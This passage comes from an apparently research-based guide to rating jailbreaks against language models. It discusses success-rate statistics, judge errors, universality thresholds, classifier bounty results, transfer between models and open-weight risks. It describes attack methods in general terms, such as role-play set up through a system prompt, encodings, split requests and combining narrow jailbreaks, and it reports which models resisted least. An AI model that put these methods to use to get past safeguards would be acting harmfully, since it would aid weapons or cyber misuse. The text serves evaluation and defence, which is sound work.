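The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures only the quality of the answers the jailbreak obtained. The tax reached 92% in the worst case. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under one jailbreak it lost 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8% of its answers correct. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and the researchers found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy, so a high success rate was not evidence of useful answers.

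Nikolić and colleagues also found that the jailbreak tax was about the same for larger and smaller models, but that result no longer holds for newer models. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under the strongest attack in the study. For each jailbreak, the researchers took the best of ten ways of asking, as a determined attacker would, which lowers the measured loss.

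A rater should therefore not assume that a jailbroken model gives poor answers, especially if the evidence comes from an older or weaker model. Jailbreaks may still reduce performance considerably on long tasks. The reduction was larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary experiment where Opus 4.6 carried out a task as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks lowered its performance by 40% on average. Whether a correct answer makes the attacker more capable is a separate question.

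### Repeated attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A jailbreak that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. Testers who allow different numbers of attempts are therefore measuring different things. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The testers had taken the best of 392 answers for the first method and a single answer for the second. With 392 attempts, even a jailbreak that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

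Repeating a plain request can succeed often enough to look like a jailbreak. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2 unaltered 100 times, every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and half got at least one that the stricter judge accepted. Chouldechova and colleagues asked a similar model each request 50 times with its randomness turned up and got at least one success on 83% of requests, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak in the study they were checking. To attribute success to a technique rather than to repetition, a tester has to give plain requests as many attempts as the jailbreak gets.

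More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. In one example from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relied on mass repetition had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correcting for false alarms.

The formula also holds only if p is the same for every request, which is rarely realistic. An average of 2% could mean that every request has a 2% chance, in which case 100 attempts at each will succeed at least once on about 87% of them. It could also mean that 2% of requests always work and the rest never do, in which case extra attempts don't help the attacker. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead lets p vary between requests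 according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a request as a success only if all k attempts work, which has probability p^k when each attempt works with probability p. A jailbreak that works 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in five attempts, but it has only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times. This stricter count suits an attacker who needs the model's help at every step of a long job, but for one who needs a single piece of code, it is enough to count whether any attempt works.

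A jailbreak that fails in every test may still work occasionally. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, because at that rate a run of n failures would happen only about 5% of the time. After fifty failures, the rate could still be as high as 6%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed. A tester needs about 300 failures, with no successes, to lower the bound to 1%. The bound applies only to the requests, wordings and settings tested, and it doesn't measure how many attempts an attacker could make before the developer's monitoring detected them.

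### What a report has to state

Another rater can interpret a success rate only if the report gives the conditions behind it:

- Model version and date. Fable 5 kept its name when Anthropic added a new classifier, so a result from early June may not hold for the model that returned on 1 July.
- Settings. These include the degree of randomness, the thinking effort, any standing instructions to the model, and which safeguards were switched on.
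- Attempts. The report should give the number per request, the rule for stopping, and the result for plain requests with the same number of attempts. It should also make clear whether the rate is a share of answers or a share of requests.
- Judge. The report needs the definition of success, the name and version of the judge, and its error rates on a sample that people have labelled, preferably for each model and technique.

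Goel and colleagues also ask testers to keep the full log of prompts and responses, which lets others apply a different test of success later.

Suppose a tester tries a technique ten times on each of 40 requests, and two human readers accept 31 of the 400 answers as usable. The success rate per attempt is 7.75%. If that rate were the same for every request, about 22 requests should have produced at least one usable answer. Only 12 did (30%), so the technique probably works fairly well on some requests and hardly at all on the others. A report that gave only the rate per attempt or only the rate per request would hide this difference.

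## Counting the tasks, wordings and settings in which it works

After deciding what counts as a success, a rater has to find out how much of one model's forbidden behaviour the technique unlocks. The harmful task, the wording of the prompt and the setting can all vary. The setting might be a chat window, a long conversation or a program in which the model uses tools.

### Where testers draw the line for universality

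Universality measures how many harmful tasks a jailbreak works on, but testers usually report it as a yes-or-no label, and they use different thresholds. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a universal jailbreak as one that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a single field, such as chemical weapons. They had in mind a person without scientific training who wants to make a weapon. This person needs help with many separate steps, cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, and needs specific instructions instead of general knowledge. A universal jailbreak gives them roughly the same help as a model without safeguards.

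*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research non-profit FAR.AI, defines a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets no number and requires only that an attack work across "a range of malicious requests". The draft CJS scale scores breadth in steps rather than against a single threshold, starting at zero for a technique that works on only one software flaw.

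The same result can receive different labels under different standards. A technique that gets a model to answer seven out of eight questions about chemical weapons has a success rate of 87.5%, which makes it universal by FAR.AI's threshold. It would fall just short in Anthropic's most recent tests, which required all eight, and would be in the middle of CNAS's scale.

Errors by the judge can also change which jailbreaks pass a fixed threshold. FAR.AI's automated judges missed 23.6% of the successes that human readers identified and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those rates held for every jailbreak, one that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the threshold. Judges probably miss borderline answers more often than complete ones, so the effect on strong jailbreaks may be smaller. Still, FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks are more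 likely to be too low than too high.

A jailbreak's success in one field is weak evidence that it will work in another, because developers protect some fields much more heavily than others. AISI found that some safeguards, such as an extra monitoring model, cover only one category of request, and that jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biology. Timm and colleagues found ten jailbreaks that were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 when an expert assembled the prompts, and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. The field hardly matters when a model's safeguards are weak everywhere. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports success rates of 98 to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every field tested. A report that calls a jailbreak universal should therefore name the field and give the number of tasks.

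### How Anthropic counted universal jailbreaks

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts, from tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the first test, Sharma and colleagues gave outside testers ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten. A language model graded each answer against a list of points taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average.

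About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports passed all ten questions. Nine passed more than six, but when the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed more than five. Success depended heavily on the question, since only four reports answered the hardest one and more than 30 answered the easiest. The classifiers in this test also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have deployed them in that form.

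Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week and challenged testers to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts, and four of them got detailed answers to all eight questions. The company judged that only one of the four had a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that worked on every question. A second was borderline, because the tester had to change the prompt substantially for some questions and supply parts of the answer to the last one. The other two did not meet the contest's criteria.

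In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four generations of the classifiers, again using eight questions and the half-detail rule. They call a jailbreak high-risk if it answers at least six questions and count it as universal if it answers all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
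| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version for general use, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system. They found only one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to develop and drew answers to six or seven of the eight questions. The first prototype had resisted jailbreaks by blocking nearly everything, but this system refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests.

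The absence of universal jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on the newest system does not establish that it is more resistant than the oldest, on which testers found four in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 on average and none about 32% of the time. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic replaced four of the questions and raised the rewards between tests. It also gave the later testers practice questions with marking schemes, which should have made their work easier and so counts in the newest system's favour.

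A count of zero universal jailbreaks also depends on who did the testing. Bounty hunters found none for the third system, but Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. FAR.AI's prompts produced none for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Gleave writes that a universal jailbreak has got that model to help with cyberattacks. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the time of its report.

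These counts contain even less information about narrow jailbreaks. The high-risk totals leave out any attack that got answers to five or fewer questions, and for the last two systems Anthropic cut the rewards for such attacks, so testers had less reason to report them. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected to the first contest because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap.

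The reply to Willison is that making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. Over ten independent steps, the attacker would get detailed answers to all of them only 0.6% of the time. But attackers can fill gaps from textbooks or other AI models, and they can combine several narrow jailbreaks, as some people who passed all eight questions in the public contest may have done. In hacking, a single answer can be enough. Willison's objection is therefore stronger where one answer can do the damage than where an amateur needs a long chain of correct ones.

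### Whether a jailbreak survives rewording

In 2023, researchers used automated searches to find near-gibberish strings that made models answer forbidden questions when a user added them to a request. Changing a few characters often made the strings fail. A technique stated in plain language, such as asking the model to play a character who has no rules, depends more on meaning than on exact text, so it usually still works when reworded.

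Developers have become better at recognising disguised and reworded requests. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested 5,681 jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, using disguises absent from their classifiers' training. The model blocked 14% of such attempts alone and about 95% with the classifiers. No single way of transforming the text got answers to all ten test questions.

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues measured the effect of wording on newer models. They broke publicly known jailbreaks into 67 components, including role-play, false claims of authority and encodings. They rewrote most of the components because developers tend to block the exact wording of popular prompts. A program then combined the components at random into 1,000 prompt templates, and one experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random templates and 77% of the tester's were universal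 in at least one field. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Raters disagree about how serious a prompt is if it stops working when a few words change. Some would call it minor because a developer can block that text, while others reply that an attacker can simply rewrite it. The results for Grok 4.5 largely support the second view, because someone who knew which components to combine succeeded with most of the templates they wrote. The results for Fable 5 support it much less, since 1,500 combinations failed, although Timm and colleagues didn't test attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more effective against strong safeguards.

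Rewriting a request can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that each split up the request and disguised the reply. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker who has to keep rewriting a request may get past the safeguard again but receive a less useful answer.

Even the machine-made strings of 2023 were replaceable, because the search program could produce another when a developer blocked the first. Fewer people have the skill to run such a program, though. A rater can test how replaceable a prompt is by asking someone other than its finder to write ten new versions from a short description of the technique. If most of them work, the original's brittleness hardly matters. If all ten fail, this is some evidence that the finding is narrow, but only when the technique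 is used by people with similar skill to that writer.

Every new version of a request has to ask for the same harmful thing. In many of the best-scoring reports in Sharma and colleagues' contest, the testers had reworded dangerous questions until they were close to harmless, or had obtained very long answers that earned marks by covering so much ground, and so had not really defeated the classifiers. To avoid this problem, Timm and colleagues wrote half of their 360 requests so that the harm lay in the technical content itself, and had outside specialists check whether a harmless-sounding version could get the same information. The Amazon finding has the same problem, because asking for repairs changed the task as well as the wording.

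### Repairing a technique from one example

A developer who learns of a new jailbreak usually has only a few examples of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a few examples are enough to block the whole technique. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six known techniques. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per technique, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers used these to train a classifier that checks prompts before the protected model answers. They tested the defence on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

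The trained classifier cut attackers' success rate by an average of 99.6% when they used the same techniques for new requests. When Peng and colleagues tried variants the defence had not seen, such as a different cipher or fictional frame, the reduction was 93.6%. The share of the original success rate that remained was therefore sixteen times as large for new variants (6.4%) as for known ones (0.4%).

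They also tried a simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to block. It worked well on the original techniques after one example, but its effectiveness dropped much more on the variants than the trained classifier's did. A filter that matches text mostly blocks particular prompts, whereas a classifier trained on many imitations comes closer to blocking the technique behind them.

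Prompts that a developer can block with one repair form a single problem, which is a further reason to rate the technique. A rater needs the second figure, for unseen variants, before lowering a rating, because it shows how well the repair has covered the technique. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its June repair is of the first kind.

The experiment was easier than real repair work in several ways. The researchers fixed the variants in advance, while a real attacker would keep trying until something got past the new classifier. They also assumed that the developer can recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. The classifier caused few extra false alarms partly because it had to distinguish odd prompts from ordinary conversation. Making that distinction is harder when the prompts resemble routine work, as Amazon's did.

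### Languages, long conversations, agents and products

A safeguard may handle fewer languages than the model it protects, even if developers train it on translated examples, as Sharma and colleagues did. AISI warns that an attacker could converse with a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. Testers also need to check the content of the answers, because most of the translated prompts that Nguyen and colleagues tried avoided a refusal but produced nothing useful. Agreed methods are still being developed, and a July 2026 brief on multilingual tests for weapons and cyber risks, listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, has "Emerging Practices" in its title.

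**Long conversations.** An attacker who has many turns can approach a forbidden subject gradually or use a code agreed on earlier. Classifiers that check each reply on its own may miss this. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced such a classifier with one that checks each reply together with the preceding conversation, high-risk jailbreaks per attempt fell by about half, although the newer figure is based on only two cases. FAR.AI's tests used one message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who adapts over many turns.

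When a model works as an agent, it carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A jailbreak then has to stay effective over many steps, and a preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that it may considerably reduce the quality of the work. Timm and colleagues point out that tools also give attackers another way to attack, because models sometimes give more weight to a tool's results than to what the user says. Neither Timm and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues tested agents.

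A company that builds a product on a model usually adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, which carry more weight with the model than the user's messages do. Developers who pay for direct access to the model can write these instructions themselves. In Anthropic's public contest, role-play set up through the system prompt was among the most successful strategies, but a customer of someone else's product could not use it in that form. Other failures come from the product rather than the model. One report in the 2025 bounty programme looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software error, which let through up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) after the classifier had flagged a reply.

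There is little evidence on whether a failure in one setting carries over to another. In the clearest case, UK testers built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 and extended it to agentic work within days. This shows that carry-over is possible with extra effort, but it is one jailbreak on one model, and CNAS gives no success rates for either setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate tests for fixed jailbreak prompts, conversations of several turns, agentic tasks, and hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads. Until there is better evidence, a rater should mark an untested setting as unknown rather than enter a zero or assume that a result from the chat window applies.

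### A grid of 600 trials

Suppose a tester chooses 20 harmful tasks in one field, ten wordings of a technique and three settings, and runs every combination once, for a total of 600 trials, or 30 per task. Finding A succeeds in 9 of the 30 trials for every task. Finding B succeeds in all 30 trials for six tasks and in none for the other 14. Both succeed 180 times, an average success rate of 30%.

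| Measure | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 30% | 30% |
| Tasks unlocked by at least one wording and setting | 20 | 6 |
| Tasks expected with one random choice of wording and setting per task | 6 | 6 |
| Tasks expected with five different random choices per task | about 17 | 6 |
| Tasks unlocked by the best single wording and setting | between 6 and 20 | 6 |

The two findings are equally useful to someone who makes one attempt at each task. An attacker who can choose the wording and setting can succeed at all 20 tasks with A but only six with B, and does not need to know in advance which choices work. Five random tries per task are enough to succeed at about 17 tasks with A, while the total for B stays at six however many tries the attacker makes.

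The last row depends on where A's successes fall. If the same nine choices work for every task, an attacker can use any one of them to unlock all 20 tasks, which makes A universal under every definition that requires only one field. If the successes are spread evenly over the grid, each choice unlocks just six tasks, and the attacker has to search again for each new task. That is harder for an amateur, who cannot easily tell when the search has succeeded. All nine successes could also lie in one setting, and A might then be harmless in a product that doesn't offer that setting.

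A report should therefore give the number of tasks unlocked by at least one combination of wording and setting, and the number unlocked by the best single combination. It should give both numbers for each setting and for the whole grid. It can also include the average, but not as a replacement, because A and B have the same average.

With 30 trials per task, the judge has many chances to mark a trial as successful by mistake. If a task has only one or two successful trials, the tester should rerun them and have a person read the answers before counting the task.

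## Testing how many models it affects

A grid of tasks, wordings and settings covers a single model. To find out whether the technique works on other models, a tester has to repeat at least part of the grid on them.

### How testers measure transfer

A transfer test starts with a jailbreak found on one model, called the source model. The tester chooses a set of target models and a fixed set of harmful requests, then sends every target the same prompts. The results go in a table with a row for each jailbreak, a column for each model and a success rate in each cell. The table also needs a row for the plain requests, since some models answer many of them without a jailbreak.

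The source model counts as affected, but its success rate is a poor guide to the others, since the finder kept the jailbreak because it worked there. A low rate on another model may mean that the technique fails on that model, or only that the exact text fails, in which case an attacker who spent an hour adapting it might do much better.

The table describes only the models tested, as they were on the day of the test. If ten models all resist a jailbreak, the 95% upper bound on the share of all models it affects is about 26%. That bound holds only if the ten are a random sample and fail independently. Testers usually pick models that are popular, cheap or already set up on their own machines, and several often come from one developer. To say anything about untested models, a rater needs some explanation of why jailbreaks transfer between models.

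### Attack strings that were less universal than claimed

The belief that jailbreaks carry over from model to model owes much to the near-gibberish strings of 2023. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed such strings on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open-weight models, and tried them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6% of the requests, PaLM 2 with 66.0%, Claude 1 with 47.9%, GPT-4 with 46.9% and Claude 2 with 2.1%. Without a string, GPT-3.5 had complied with 1.8% and GPT-4 with 8.0%. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the two GPT models than its table does.)

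These rates count a request as a success if any of four strings worked. A single string developed on both families reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 29.1% on GPT-4. When one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, nearly all of them succeeded.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the procedure and tested the strings on 13 open models. They judged success with a classifier, whereas Zou and colleagues had originally checked for stock phrases. They also subtracted the success rate of the same requests without the strings. The strings worked on some models but did not raise the success rate on others, including Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B. Most of the resistant models had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that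 had only learned to imitate example answers were much more vulnerable, even though they refused plain harmful requests.

Strings developed on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that this method does not reliably find a widely transferable string, not that none exists.

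### Why some jailbreaks carry over

An early explanation for why attacks transfer between models was that the models split text into tokens in the same way. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) noted transfer among models that share a splitting method. Shared tokens can't be necessary, though, because Zou and colleagues saw their strings transfer to models with quite different tokens.

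*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested whether jailbreaks transfer between models because the models represent text internally in similar ways. The experiment used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests gave 10,329 prompts, and each model answered each prompt ten times, for about two million answers in all. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and helpful it was. A prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest of the ten.

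To compare two models, the researchers gave both 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal state each prompt produced. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose states were closest to it in each model. Two models represent text similarly if the same prompts are neighbours in both. The similarity score is the number of neighbour pairs found in both models, divided by the number found in either.

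For each of the 190 pairs of models, they then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other, in both directions. Prediction was never poor among the most similar pairs. It was also good for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems sufficient but not necessary for transfer. The pattern was tighter among models of 14 billion parameters or more.

The prediction measure (the area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a prompt which worked on the target had been stronger on the source than a prompt which failed. It can be high even when few prompts work on the target, so a rater cannot infer a success rate from these results. For example, if only the strongest 5% of the source's jailbreaks work on the target, prediction is perfect even though 95% of them fail.

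A second experiment tested whether similarity causes transfer. In three pairs of models from different families, the researchers trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless instructions. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator became more successful on the model it had copied, even though the imitator had not been trained on that model's answers to harmful requests. This training also changes other things in a model, so similarity may not be the only cause. But the result is consistent with earlier attacks that used Vicuna. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's output, which may be why strings developed on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5.

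Meade and colleagues' result for the two sizes of Llama 2 looks like a counterexample, but gibberish strings probably depend on finer details of a model than the strategies in Angell and colleagues' later study, many of which are in plain language. The later study covers only single messages to models without classifiers. Two commercial models could represent text almost identically and still differ completely in which attacks get through, if one developer runs a good classifier and the other runs none. Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers because training a model to refuse does not remove the shared weakness.

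If a rater has time for only a few tests, this suggests that the most informative success would be on an unrelated model with different safeguards. That is much better evidence that the technique is broad than success on a close relative of the source model, or on a model trained on the source's answers, which one would expect.

### Nine methods moved to eight models

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, ACL 2025) tested 17 jailbreak methods on nine models with 160 forbidden questions. For nine of the methods, it also sent the prompts generated for Vicuna unchanged to the other eight models. The table gives the share of questions answered for some of the methods and models.

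| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA (best of the nine) | 99% | 71% | 85% | 35% | 63% |
| TAP | 73% | 63% | 66% | 30% | 54% |
| GCG (the 2023 string method) | 44% | 36% | 45% | 29% | 35% |
| Average of all nine | 55% | 44% | 61% | 28% | 44% |
| No jailbreak | 44% | 38% | 49% | 39% | 40% |

On average, the transferred jailbreaks got answers to 44% of the questions, only four percentage points more than the plain questions did. The 2023 string method did worse than the plain questions.

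That average is misleading because the question set mixes topics that models mostly refuse with topics they mostly answer. Transferred jailbreaks raised the success rate from 3% to 26% for questions about illegal activities, but lowered it from 86% to 75% for questions about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues' complaint that 160 "harmful" requests were often not harmful appears to concern this set. A transfer test needs requests that the target models refuse when asked plainly, because only those can show whether the jailbreak overcomes a refusal.

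Llama 3.1 answered fewer questions with a jailbreak attached than without one. Chu and colleagues suggest that it reacts to the unusual features of jailbreak prompts as well as to the harmful request. Meade and colleagues' method would miss this effect because it records any drop below the rate without a jailbreak as zero.

A model's release date was a poor guide to its resistance to jailbreaks. In the direct tests, where each method could target each model, one popular prompt copied from a website worked on 99% of questions on Vicuna, 13% on Llama 2 and none on Llama 3, but on 100% on DeepSeek-V3, the newest model in the study. An old jailbreak that one developer has dealt with can still work fully on another developer's latest release.

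### One template on 23 models

The clearest recent case of a jailbreak that works on different developers' models is a single reusable template that an independent researcher tested in 2026. The researcher tried it on 23 models from seven developers, using 179 requests for help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Only answers with a perfect score for specificity and helpfulness counted as successes. The researcher ran many of the models twice, first with extended reasoning off or at its minimum and then with it set to high.

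| Model | Result with the template |
|---|---|
| All DeepSeek models tested, Llama 4 Maverick | close to 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% without reasoning, 23.5% with it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% without reasoning, 99% with it |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 of 29 hacking requests without reasoning, 19 with it |
| Kimi K3 | 20% without reasoning, 0% with it |
| Grok 4.5 | one harmful answer |
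| Muse Spark 1.1 | none |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |

Nine models answered between 84% and 100% of the requests in this template, and 19 (all but four) gave at least one fully successful answer, so the number of models affected depends on the threshold. Kimi K2.5 could fall on either side of a 50% threshold, depending on whether the user turns reasoning on. Claude Opus 4.6 fully answered none of the requests in the template, but it answered 15 of them when asked plainly, mostly on the grounds that the information was well documented in public.

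The figures come from one pass through the requests, and a language model did the scoring. A biologist who read some of the Gemini and Grok answers found gaps and scientific errors, but also extensive detail that someone could act on.

The results also changed over time. When the researcher first tried the template, between September and November 2025, Grok 4 was among the models it broke most reliably. In later tests, Grok models were much more resistant. A report on transfer therefore needs a separate date for each column.

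### How far current models differ

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by a company that tests AI models, publishes the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak succeeds. It covers 54 models for chemical and biological weapons. These are the figures for three releases of November 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
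| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan held a public contest with 24 models from 16 to 27 November. Attackers' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 38-fold difference. In 100 independent attempts, an attacker would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards and a more than 99% chance against Gemini 4 Neon's.

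Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another comparison on 1 December. Its Safety Index combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. The score also rewards a model for answering harmless requests on the same subjects, so a model that refuses everything does not come first. The firm tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker would run them that way. A closed model's score therefore includes the effect of any safeguards the developer has added around it, while an open-weight model's score depends only on its training.

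Like MLCommons' benchmark, both comparisons mix many attacks, so they cannot show how many models any one attack affects. They are still useful for choosing which models to test. Almost any technique will look broad in a transfer test on the five weakest models and narrow in a test on the five strongest.

### Turning the table into a count

Even with a complete table and a fixed threshold, finding that a technique works on eight of twelve models can mean very different things.

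Models from one developer often share training data and safeguards, so their failures are not separate pieces of evidence. Statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with an effective number,

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where n is the number of models, m the number from each developer, and r the correlation between results within one developer's range. For twelve models from three developers and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 12 ÷ 3.4, or about 3.5. The tester would have learned little more than from one model per developer. The correlation is hard to estimate from so few developers, and it varies with the technique. In the 23-model test, the DeepSeek models all failed together, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed completely while three later Claude models held. What models need to have in common is their safeguards, and the developer's name is only a rough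 sign of that. A simple precaution is to report the number of developers next to the number of models. The Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), the score that the bounty programme 0DIN uses, has a separate term for each.

Weakly guarded models inflate the count. If a model already answers half the requests when asked plainly, a jailbreak that raises that to 60% has little effect but still passes a 50% threshold. The tester can subtract each model's plain-request rate from its rate with the jailbreak, or count only models that refuse nearly all of the plain requests. The second rule is stricter and usually easier to explain. In June, it would have excluded most of the comparison models from any count for the Amazon finding, since they reportedly gave the same help without a jailbreak.

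A plain count also treats a model with a few thousand users like one with hundreds of millions. Consider two techniques, with invented numbers:

| | Technique P | Technique Q |
|---|---|---|
| Models on which it works | 1 | 6 |
| Users of each model | 300 million | 4 million |
| Success rate above that of plain requests | 40% | 90% |
| Users × success rate | 120 million | 21.6 million |

Q affects six times as many models as P. Weighted by use, however, P is more than five times as broad, even though it works less than half as often. The six small models would need about 22 million users each for Q to match P on the weighted measure.

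The weighted figure is an index, not a count of people, because many people use several models, and one download of an open-weight model may serve one person or a whole company's customers. Comparable user numbers are also hard to find, so a rater may have to use rough bands.

Weighting by use suits failures that reach people in ordinary use, such as a model that starts giving dangerous medical advice. It doesn't suit deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with an attack can open an account with whichever model works. FAR.AI's claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model rests on this reasoning. For deliberate misuse, the capability of the strongest affected model matters more than how many people use it. If all six of Q's models are much weaker than P's, P is still the more serious finding, but because of capability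 rather than popularity.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models complicate the count further because a developer cannot fix copies people have already downloaded. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards from these models, pass copies on, and run them on private machines where nobody monitors them. A jailbreak works on a downloaded copy for as long as anyone keeps the file, whereas it affects a closed model only until the developer fixes the problem.

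The most discussed example is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company warned the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing. Selected security partners had access during that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released all 320 billion parameters under a permissive licence.

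In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability and its safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Including GLM-5.3 in a transfer table would therefore add one to the count for nearly every jailbreak, and that increase would reflect the weakness of GLM-5.3's safeguards more than the strength of the jailbreak.

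The study compared the abilities of GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking skills. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. The difference between 50 and 56 could easily be due to chance, so the two models are about equal on these tests. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also rated GLM-5.3's hacking ability highly for an open-weight model in its own assessment, published on 17 September.

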